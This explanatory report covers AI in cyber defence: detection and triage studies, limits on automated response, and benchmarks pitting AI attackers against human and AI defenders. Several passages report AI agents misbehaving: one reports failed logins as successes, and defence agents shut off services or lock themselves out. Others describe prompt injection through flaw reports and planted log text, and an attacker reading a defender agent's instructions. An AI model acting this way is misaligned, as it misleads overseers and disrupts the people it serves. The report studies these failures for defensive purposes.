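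6. Give the AI no power to release its own fix. It reads flaw reports from strangers, which can contain prompt injections, and a report can also be honestly wrong about the cause.
7. Install the new version on a few machines first, keep the old one ready, and watch for crashes and missing attachments. If the flaw is already under attack, shorten this trial to hours. Afterwards, check which version every machine is actually running, since one that was switched off during the update still has the flaw.

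## Using AI to detect and stop a break-in

Some flaws stay open until the company installs a fix, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw. So the company also has to detect intruders and stop them before they reach their goal.

Detecting and stopping a break-in takes five steps. Computers record events, such as logins, programs starting and connections between machines. Detection software flags the suspicious ones. In triage, an analyst or an AI agent investigates each alert and decides whether it is real. If it is, somebody contains the attack, for example by disconnecting a machine. The company then recovers by rebuilding machines, replacing passwords and restoring altered data.

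The defence succeeds if

detection time + response time < the attacker's time to the goal.

Suppose an intruder on an employee's laptop needs 40 minutes to find and copy the email archive. Detection software flags the intruder after 5 minutes, the alert waits 30 minutes in a queue, and an analyst takes 15 minutes to investigate and 2 to disconnect the laptop. The whole response takes 52 minutes, so the intruder finishes copying the archive 12 minutes before the laptop is disconnected. Instant detection would save only 5 minutes, whereas a shorter queue could save up to 30. The company could also slow the intruder down by removing the laptop's direct access to the archive.

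### Three ways to flag an attack

Signatures are rules that describe known signs of an attack, such as the hash of a malicious file or a mail program that starts a command shell. They are fast and easy to check, but they miss attack methods that nobody has described yet.

Baselines record what is normal for each person and machine, and flag departures from it. If an employee who opens 50 emails a day suddenly opens 20,000, a baseline can catch this even if the attacker's method is new. But honest people can also trigger false alarms when they change jobs, buy laptops or work late, and an attacker who moves slowly may never be flagged.

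A language model can read several events together. A login from a new laptop, a new access key and a large download may each be ordinary, but all three within ten minutes at night look like a theft. The model can also look up whether the employee is travelling.

AI models are too slow and expensive to read every event. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured up to 6.1 seconds and $0.009 per alert. At that rate, a million events would take one model about 70 days and cost $9,000. Companies therefore usually use cheaper software to select which events go to the model, and the model cannot catch an attack that this software does not pass on.

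Canale compared detection methods in a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. The last column of the table shows the share of attacks each method found when it could raise only ten false alarms a day.

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
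| Combined signals, with less weight on common ones | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals from tuned rules, linked across people and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Signatures found the most attacks, but no team of ordinary size could check 4,640 false alarms a day.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which ten are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

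- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 analysts working eight hours a day to find about ten real alarms. A detector that caught every hostile event would hardly change this, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise the share of real ones to 9%.

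In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used this kind of calculation to conclude that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. The fallacy is to judge a detector by its accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

Tests with equal numbers of real and false alerts can lead to the same mistake. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly judged 96 of 100 alerts, half of which were real. Its four errors were all false alerts that it accepted as real, or 8% of the 50 false ones. If it did equally well on the company's 1,000 false alarms, 80 would remain, and only 11% of the alerts that reached analysts would be real, though that would still be a large improvement on 1%.

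### When combining signals helps

The company could require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If both are as good as the one above and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both flag an average of 9.8 of the ten hostile events and only about one harmless event a day. About 91% of alarms would then be real.

The detectors' mistakes are usually related. An administrator who repairs a server at night triggers one alert for the unusual hour and another for the unusual commands. If a tenth of the harmless events that trigger one detector also trigger the other, requiring both to agree still leaves 100 false alarms, and only 9% of alarms are real. It also misses every attack that leaves only one kind of sign.

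In Canale's simulation, the best method gave every person and machine a risk score that rose with each signal and faded over several hours. It also passed part of the score on to connected people and machines. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, passing on the score raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% when the attack left traces in several layers of the system, but only from 63% to 66% when the attack stayed in one layer.

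The simulation recorded every layer and nearly always linked each laptop to its owner, which makes combining signals easier than in most real companies. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the same methods had only one kind of log and raised just one correct alert about the hired attackers, even with 100 false alarms a day. Detection also got worse when Canale made the simulated company ten times larger and kept the limit of ten false alarms. The share of attacks that one of the better methods found fell from 62% to 32%.

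### What language models do to the queue

Language models are good at removing false alarms, but they also dismiss real attacks. Gemini 4 cut Canale's false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but it also dismissed 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had found, which removed them from the analysts' queue. A cheaper Gemini model dismissed 17.

Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. With this policy and better input signals, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, but in three new simulations it missed 4 of 23. The policy also limits the harm from misleading text that attackers plant in logs.

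*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack, 225 of which were real. The agents could search the surrounding logs, but they missed between 40% and 70% of the real alerts, often because a search returned nothing and they took that as proof that the alert was false. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 errors this way but introduced 79 new ones.

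The researchers then built a system called AIDA. One agent proposes a decision, and another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning. A judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the real alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

This test was easier than it looks because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 real alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. A filter that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the real alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the five common designs than for AIDA, which still needs to be tested on quieter attacks.

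Amazon reports that its own investigation agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false alarms in a test on replayed incidents (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026, *SIR-Bench*). The paper gives rates of 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts, but those figures come from daily operations, not from the same cases. Rejecting 73.4% of the company's 1,000 daily false alarms would still leave 266 a day.

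### Do learning systems recognise new attacks?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions when it worked so well elsewhere. They argued that learning systems are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and genuine email, and most new spam resembles old spam. A detector of new attacks has no examples of them, so it can only learn what normal activity looks like and flag everything else. This works only if its examples cover all normal activity, and real networks change too much for that. Each mistake wastes an analyst's time or lets an intruder through.

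Language models might weaken Sommer and Paxson's argument, because these models are trained on text about many attacks and can reason about why an intruder would take a given action. The evidence so far mostly supports the argument, but it comes from small models.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, on traffic from one network and tested it on another. It wrongly flagged 78% of harmless traffic. XGBoost, a conventional method built from decision trees, did much better. RoBERTa did better when the researchers altered attack traffic to avoid detection, so neither was better overall. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which the accuracy of BERT, a similar model, fell from 98% to 79% on attacks from a later period. The conventional methods in that study also got worse.

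Canale's full system, with Gemini 4 at the end, detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of other attacks. Most of that gap comes from the rules, since Gemini 4 received only what they flagged. But a small language model that Canale trained for triage also did worse on unfamiliar types of attack, wrongly closing 36% of alerts about them, compared with 11% for familiar types. More training on the same examples reduced these rates to 13% and 2%.

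Sommer and Paxson's argument holds for detectors trained on labelled examples. Whether it also holds for general models is an open question, because none of these studies gave a leading general model the full logs of attacks invented after its training.

### Searching without an alert

Sometimes no alert fires, and analysts have to search the logs for signs of an intruder. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. Each agent got a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing recorded attacks, drawn from a set of 106 procedures. With no hints, it had to report when each malicious event happened. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords. No model passed. Opus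 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells an automated security operations platform and benefits if general models look inadequate on their own. According to SecurityBrief US, its chief executive claims 95% accuracy in customers' networks when models get additional tools, but that figure does not come from this test. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 46%, which is probably an average over tactics. If so, a few tactics must produce most of the events.

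The 3.8% figure also understates how useful a model might be, because one correct report can be enough to start an investigation. And developers have released several stronger models since April.

Models do far better when asked specific questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested them with 31 questions about two recorded attacks, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. However, most questions came with context from earlier answers, the exercise has been public for years, and some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without opening the logs. Doubling the budget for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On hacking tasks, the same model improved from 76.1% to 86.4% when its budget rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per task.

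### Analysts who work with an AI

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial of almost the same work as in the phishing example. Bono asked 167 professional analysts to classify 25 reported emails each. Some worked without AI. Others saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, with the suspicious emails at the top of the queue. Another group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

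With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from letting the agent close emails it judged harmless, so analysts didn't have to read them. The 6.5 figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. If a fifth of reported emails were phishing, and the agent caught only 80% of those and was wrong in 20% of its warnings, analysts would find about three times as many per minute.

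Bono also gave the analysts some false verdicts. When the agent called a phishing email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without AI. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that having people recheck such emails gains little. But the analysts who saw the verdict still caught the other 54%, all of which automatic closing would miss. A company using the agent could instead have analysts check a random sample of closed emails without showing them the verdict.

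Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an AI assistant in a university's security centre. The assistant could search logs and draft reports but not change anything. Its heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The analysts used it for real work, but they chose whether to use it, and the savings were based on their own estimates of how long the work took without AI.

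### A contest over 37 machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could act to stop an intruder, not just investigate alerts. The tests used a cyber range, a practice network of 37 virtual machines where attacks do no harm. An automatic tool attacked the network in 134 two-hour sessions. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

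The researchers penalized the defender for the time each machine spent under the attacker's control or disabled by the defender. The automated defenders, none of them language models, were a simple rule that acted on every alert and two agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same task. The table gives average penalties in sessions with simulated staff at work, and lower numbers are better.

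| Defender | Damage by a wide-ranging attacker | Disruption by the defender | Total | Total against a focused attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

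The automated defenders limited the attacker's damage but disabled too many healthy machines, mainly because ordinary work by the simulated staff set off alerts. Training an agent with false alarms reduced this problem. People did far better against the wide-ranging attacker, but against the focused one their results were about the same as doing nothing.

Only two people faced the wide-ranging attacker and three faced the focused one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The amount of harm also depends on how much the organisation values keeping its machines running. The study shows that an agent can stop most of an attack and still leave the company worse off than if the agent had done nothing, but not how a current language model would do with the same controls.

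### Which actions to automate

In Canale's simulation, automatic response contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert. Only the automatic response would usually be fast enough to stop an intruder who needs 20 minutes. But it contained only 17 attacks, while human review contained 32, and 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity.

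Whether to act on an alert depends on the costs of both mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *L* the loss that the action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*).

If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $200 and a successful break-in through it costs $20,000, the company should act when *p* is above about 1%. For a mail server that costs $50,000 to shut down wrongly, with an attack that would cost $200,000, *p* has to be above 20%. Only 1% of the alarms from the single detector described earlier are real, so an alarm from it would not justify shutting down the mail server.

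Waiting for more evidence raises *p* but leaves less time to stop the attacker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly.

Defenders can't use past alerts to estimate how likely the next one is to be real if an attacker triggers false alarms on purpose. For example, an attacker could enter wrong passwords for every employee and cause an automatic defence to lock the whole company out, without having to break in.

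| Action | Effect of a false alarm | How an attacker could misuse it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an email | A message arrives late | Delay a supplier's mail by imitating it | Software |
| End a session and ask for a new login | A short interruption | Interrupt the same person repeatedly | Software, with a limit per person |
| Disconnect a laptop | One employee cannot work | Trigger alerts on many laptops | Software if several independent signals agree, with a limit per hour |
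| Cancel the phishing filter's cloud login | The filter stops until staff replace the login | Switch the filter off before sending phishing | A person, unless a replacement login is ready |
| Shut down the mail server | Nobody can use email | Stop the company's work | A person |

An hourly limit on automatic actions caps the damage an attacker can trick the software into causing, but stopping a real attack on many machines will take more actions than the limit allows. When the software reaches the limit, it should immediately page someone who can authorise more. Automatic blocks should also expire unless a person confirms them. This limits the harm from mistaken blocks, but it gives an intruder another chance if nobody confirms a correct one in time.

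The company has to test what each action does in practice. Nyberg and colleagues' first version of network isolation also stopped the isolated machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. Some shutdown commands never ran, and the simulated staff switched machines back on until the researchers took away that ability. After every automatic action, the software should therefore check from another machine that the suspect machine is disconnected, and keep one protected channel open for the suspect machine's logs.

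## Tests of AI attackers, human hackers and AI defenders

Most of the defence tests described so far used recorded attacks, simulated attacks or an automatic attack tool. A human-level attacker, meaning one that plans and adapts at least as well as a skilled professional hacker, is harder to defend against, so testing whether AI can stop one requires an opponent with that level of skill.

A test also needs an active defender. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time and the attacker can try five times. If nobody is watching, the attacker gets in about 83% of the time. If a defender notices half of the failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker after noticing one, the attacker gets in about 46% of the time.

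The services have to keep running, because otherwise a defender could stop every email attack on the phishing company by switching off its mail server. Both sides need similar time and money, since either could win just by preparing longer or using more computers. Finally, somebody has to measure what professionals achieve on the same task.

### Ten professionals and an AI on a university network

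In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search a university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines, for weaknesses. Each professional was paid $2,000 and could spend up to ten hours actively working.

The researchers built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other models and a separate component checks each finding before submission. Valid findings earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

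| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an older security agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

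The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends little on the scoring method, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But the best professional scored more than four times as much as the lowest, so whether an AI counts as "human-level" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with.

The version that beat nine people cost $59 an hour, about the average pay of an American penetration tester (a person companies hire to break into their networks). The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour and beat only five people.

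ARTEMIS could investigate up to eight leads at once, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS was weak at using graphical programs, and it missed a way to control a Windows machine through a web page that showed the machine's screen, which eight of the ten professionals found. It also reported failed logins as successful. But it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers could not open it.

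The study used models from 2025, and newer ones are probably better with graphical programs. The larger limitation is that the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore compares AI and human attackers but does not show how either would do against a working defence.

### Practice networks with nobody watching

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In spring 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it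 did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The attacker starts these tests inside a small network. The AI Security Institute says the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model can therefore try thousands of passwords without consequences.

The AI Security Institute also had several leading models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, which had the same defences as the real ones. It reports that every model found something worth fixing.

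### Turning known flaws into exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, measures one part of an attack, which is turning a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 898 real flaws. For each one, the agent gets the program's source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to write an exploit that runs the agent's own code. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret value that only such an exploit can reach. Another AI then checks that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

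The table gives results from May 2026, with a two-hour limit per flaw and the models' safeguards switched off.

| Model | All flaws (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | Chrome's JavaScript engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

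GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per flaw attempted, or about $259 per working exploit. These results are for programs with standard protections turned off. With the protections on, far fewer attempts succeeded, but some still did.

No people took the test, so it shows how models compare with each other but not with professionals. It can still reveal differences that don't show up on easier tests. Epoch AI points out that many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests on which both already scored near the maximum.

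### The models of autumn 2026

By September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The safeguards were again off. The time limits may have differed from those in May, so the comparison between OpenAI's two models is the most reliable.

OpenAI also built a test from flaws of the previous three months, to avoid testing memory of old flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39.0% of it and GPT-5.6 Sol on 5.5%. OpenAI reported that they scored 100% and 78.5% on the older version of the test. The scores may have fallen partly because the newer flaws were harder, but memory of old flaws does not explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than its predecessor on the new test.

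In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests it ran with OpenAI's cooperation. The targets included current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model completed any task in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On tasks about avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This skill matters much more against monitored targets than on an undefended test range.

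The most recent result is from 1 December. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a company network. Its design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberate route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

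If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The same amount would pay an average penetration tester for about 50 minutes. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and again no security team was watching. A company whose defenders respond within an hour might still stop an attack like this one.

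Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Public versions of these models have safeguards that the tests removed. Open-weight models are easier to misuse, and in 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in the AI Security Institute's evaluations. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute warns that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

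### What AI adds to less skilled hackers

An AI could also help a person who is not yet a skilled hacker. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They gave 157 people three attacks to carry out from start to finish, and let half of the people use AI.

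AI made little clear difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance.

With about 78 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because a difference of up to roughly 16 points could be chance. The comparisons within each skill level were even less precise. The models also refused to answer some questions for half of the people who used them.

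The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All of them are older than Mythos Preview, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from autumn 2026. A novice with such a model might need little skill, because the model could carry out most of the attack.

### Twenty-three matches between AI teams

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a hacking competition site. In each match, two teams got identical machines with security flaws. One agent on each team repaired its own machine while another attacked the opponent's. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.

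| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks easier in the first two rows, but repairing one flaw may leave others open. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep services running. They often damaged their own machines by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. In 8 of the 11 matches that had a winner, neither team captured any flags (hidden codes that prove a successful attack), so the score for keeping services running decided the match.

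Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines. The other 33, or 72%, had no intruder, so the 15.2% figure is not the share of machines that stayed safe. In most of those 33 cases, the defender had repaired nothing or had interrupted a service, and the attacker failed anyway.

Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attackers' success rate and defenders' success rate on the two stricter measures of defence. This is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because there were so few matches. On the strictest measure, the results are compatible with attackers succeeding anywhere from about 4 percentage points less often than defenders to almost 30 points more often.

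The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more than defenders, because attackers had to find a way in and then work through several steps. The defenders also had full control of their machines from the start, while the attackers had only an address. People had to redirect some of the agents during the matches.

### Adding a defender to a practice network

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave both sides more time in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They first ran an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 against several practice networks with no defender, then repeated the attacks with AI defenders in place. The table shows the results when Opus 4.6 also ran the defence. On the first two networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags.

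| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | Agents controlling every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | Agents controlling every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 |
| Company network | Team of agents | 11 machines in 4 hours | 6 machines in 12 hours |
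| Two linked organisations | Team of agents | 16 machines in about 48 hours | 0 in 7 hours |

The researchers say this cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% seems to come from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the tests where agents guarded only one machine, in which the attacker still got 60% to 70% of the flags.

The perfect results on the two smaller networks are less impressive than they look, because the defenders blocked nearly all incoming connections, which made every server on the larger network unreachable. The defenders lost no points for this. A company that defended itself this way would be safe from the attacker, but its customers could not reach its servers.

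On the company network, the defender changed all the main passwords but missed the default ones on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the defender's password-change commands, including the new passwords. The attacker logged in with the default passwords, read the new ones and took control of the network. The phishing company should therefore secure its monitoring tools first and keep passwords out of their logs.

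In an earlier run, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the two to separate machines. A company that runs a defence agent has to protect the agent's instructions and passwords as carefully as a human administrator's.

The defence of the two linked organisations was more convincing. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. But comparing this result with the 16 machines taken in 48 hours exaggerates the benefit, because the defended run lasted only about seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had taken only three machines in a session of about four hours and eight in one of 11 hours.

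The defenders also had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and every administrator's password. Real defenders have similar knowledge, but they rarely know when an attack will begin. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and made more than 6,000 login attempts on the company network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say this noise probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they are.

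### Which conditions the tests met

| Test | Attacker | Active defender | Did interrupted services count against the defender? | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Professionals and AI | No | No defender | Yes, as attackers |
| AI Security Institute, Zero Energy | AI from autumn 2026 | No | No defender | No |
| Balassone and colleagues | AI from 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
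| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | AI from early 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Nyberg and colleagues, 37 machines | Automatic tool | Yes | Yes | Yes, as defenders |

None of these tests put an AI defender against professional hackers, and none put one against the strongest models of autumn 2026.

A better test would have professional hackers and leading models take turns attacking the same network, which would include simulated staff who need their email. AI defenders, human defenders and mixed teams would each protect it with the same budget. If a better defender cut attackers' success rate from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 90 runs against each defender to detect the difference reliably. With two defenders and ten hours per run, paying human attackers $60 an hour would cost about $108,000, which is expensive for a university but not for a large AI company or a government.

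The studies of the two direct contests also share authors with a commercial interest. Several work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in both studies, and the paper on the 23 matches strongly recommends that defenders adopt that software. Some of the later study's authors work for CYBER RANGES, which supplies practice networks. The researchers did publish results that reflect badly on their defenders, but independent researchers should repeat the contests.

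*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports a smaller test of a different system. The agents faced an attack modelled on DarkSide, a ransomware gang, and could take only actions from a fixed list. The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others, the surrounding software rejected the agent's report because its format was wrong, and in the last the agent chose not to act. Rejecting malformed reports prevents some dangerous mistakes, but here it also let through four attacks that the agents might have stopped.

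### Specialised models and general ones

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested alias2-mini, a small security-specialised model that a company can run on its own computers. As an attacker, it captured none of the 164 flags on one set of networks, while Opus 4.6 captured 67.

As a defender, alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks. It finished its first round of protective changes in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus 4.6. The task on those networks was to apply standard restrictions quickly, so a small model was good enough.

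It also lost no machines when it defended the two linked organisations, but existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out. The defender set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organisations' firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker.

On the company network, alias2-mini detected suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. alias2-mini also removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out by turning off password logins before setting up another way in. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines in under five hours, about the same as with no defender, because alias2-mini failed to close the routes the attacker was using.

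This comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because alias2-mini is also much smaller than Opus 4.6 and worked from instructions written for Opus. A fair test would compare the same model before and after security training, with the same tools. OpenAI's kernel searches do not isolate the effect either, because they used models of different ages. General models can be strong attackers, though. Mythos Preview, a general model, led the ExploitGym results in May.

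The software around a model can matter as much as its training. In the university study, GPT-5 scored 53.2 when run in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On a set of small hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS gave GPT-5 almost no advantage over CyAgent. ARTEMIS helped the model plan a long search across many machines, but it did not add security knowledge. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports a similar effect in an index by Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject.

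A security version of a general model may also differ from the original mainly in which requests it refuses. In the university study, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, while ARTEMIS ran on some of the same models without refusals. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, and OpenAI plans to give approved defenders a less restricted version. For defenders who have to check whether a flaw is real, access to a model that will write exploits could matter more than extra training of the model.

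The phishing company could use a small local model to apply a prepared list of restrictions to each machine, and have a stronger model or a person decide how to respond to an attacker who adapts. It should test both models on a copy of its own network while mail is being sent and received, and adjust the instructions for each model. It also needs a separate way to log in that neither model can change, in case one of them locks everyone out.

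## Arguments about whether AI defence can keep pace

Until someone tests AI defenders against the strongest attackers, predictions about who will win depend partly on general arguments about how attack differs from defence. People who make these arguments often mean different things by "keeping pace".

### Four meanings of keeping pace

| Meaning | What has to be true | How it can hold while another fails |
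|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | AI defenders do as well as human-level attackers in a fair test | Defenders find a flaw on the same day as attackers, but users take a month to install the fix, so early repair fails |
| Early repair | Users have the fix before attackers exploit the flaw | An attacker logs in with a stolen password and needs no flaw, so containment can fail |
| Containment | Defenders stop break-ins before they do harm | Defenders stop a larger share of break-ins, but attackers try so much more often that total harm rises |
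| Stable harm | Total losses from attacks do not rise | Attackers outclass the defenders in skill, but good backups keep the losses small |

Suppose attackers try to break into a group of companies 1,000 times a year. Defenders stop 90% of the attempts, and each of the 100 that succeed costs $50,000, for a total of $5 million. AI then helps the defenders stop 95%, but it also lets attackers try 5,000 times a year. Now 250 attempts succeed and the losses reach $12.5 million. The defenders would have to stop 98% to keep losses at $5 million.

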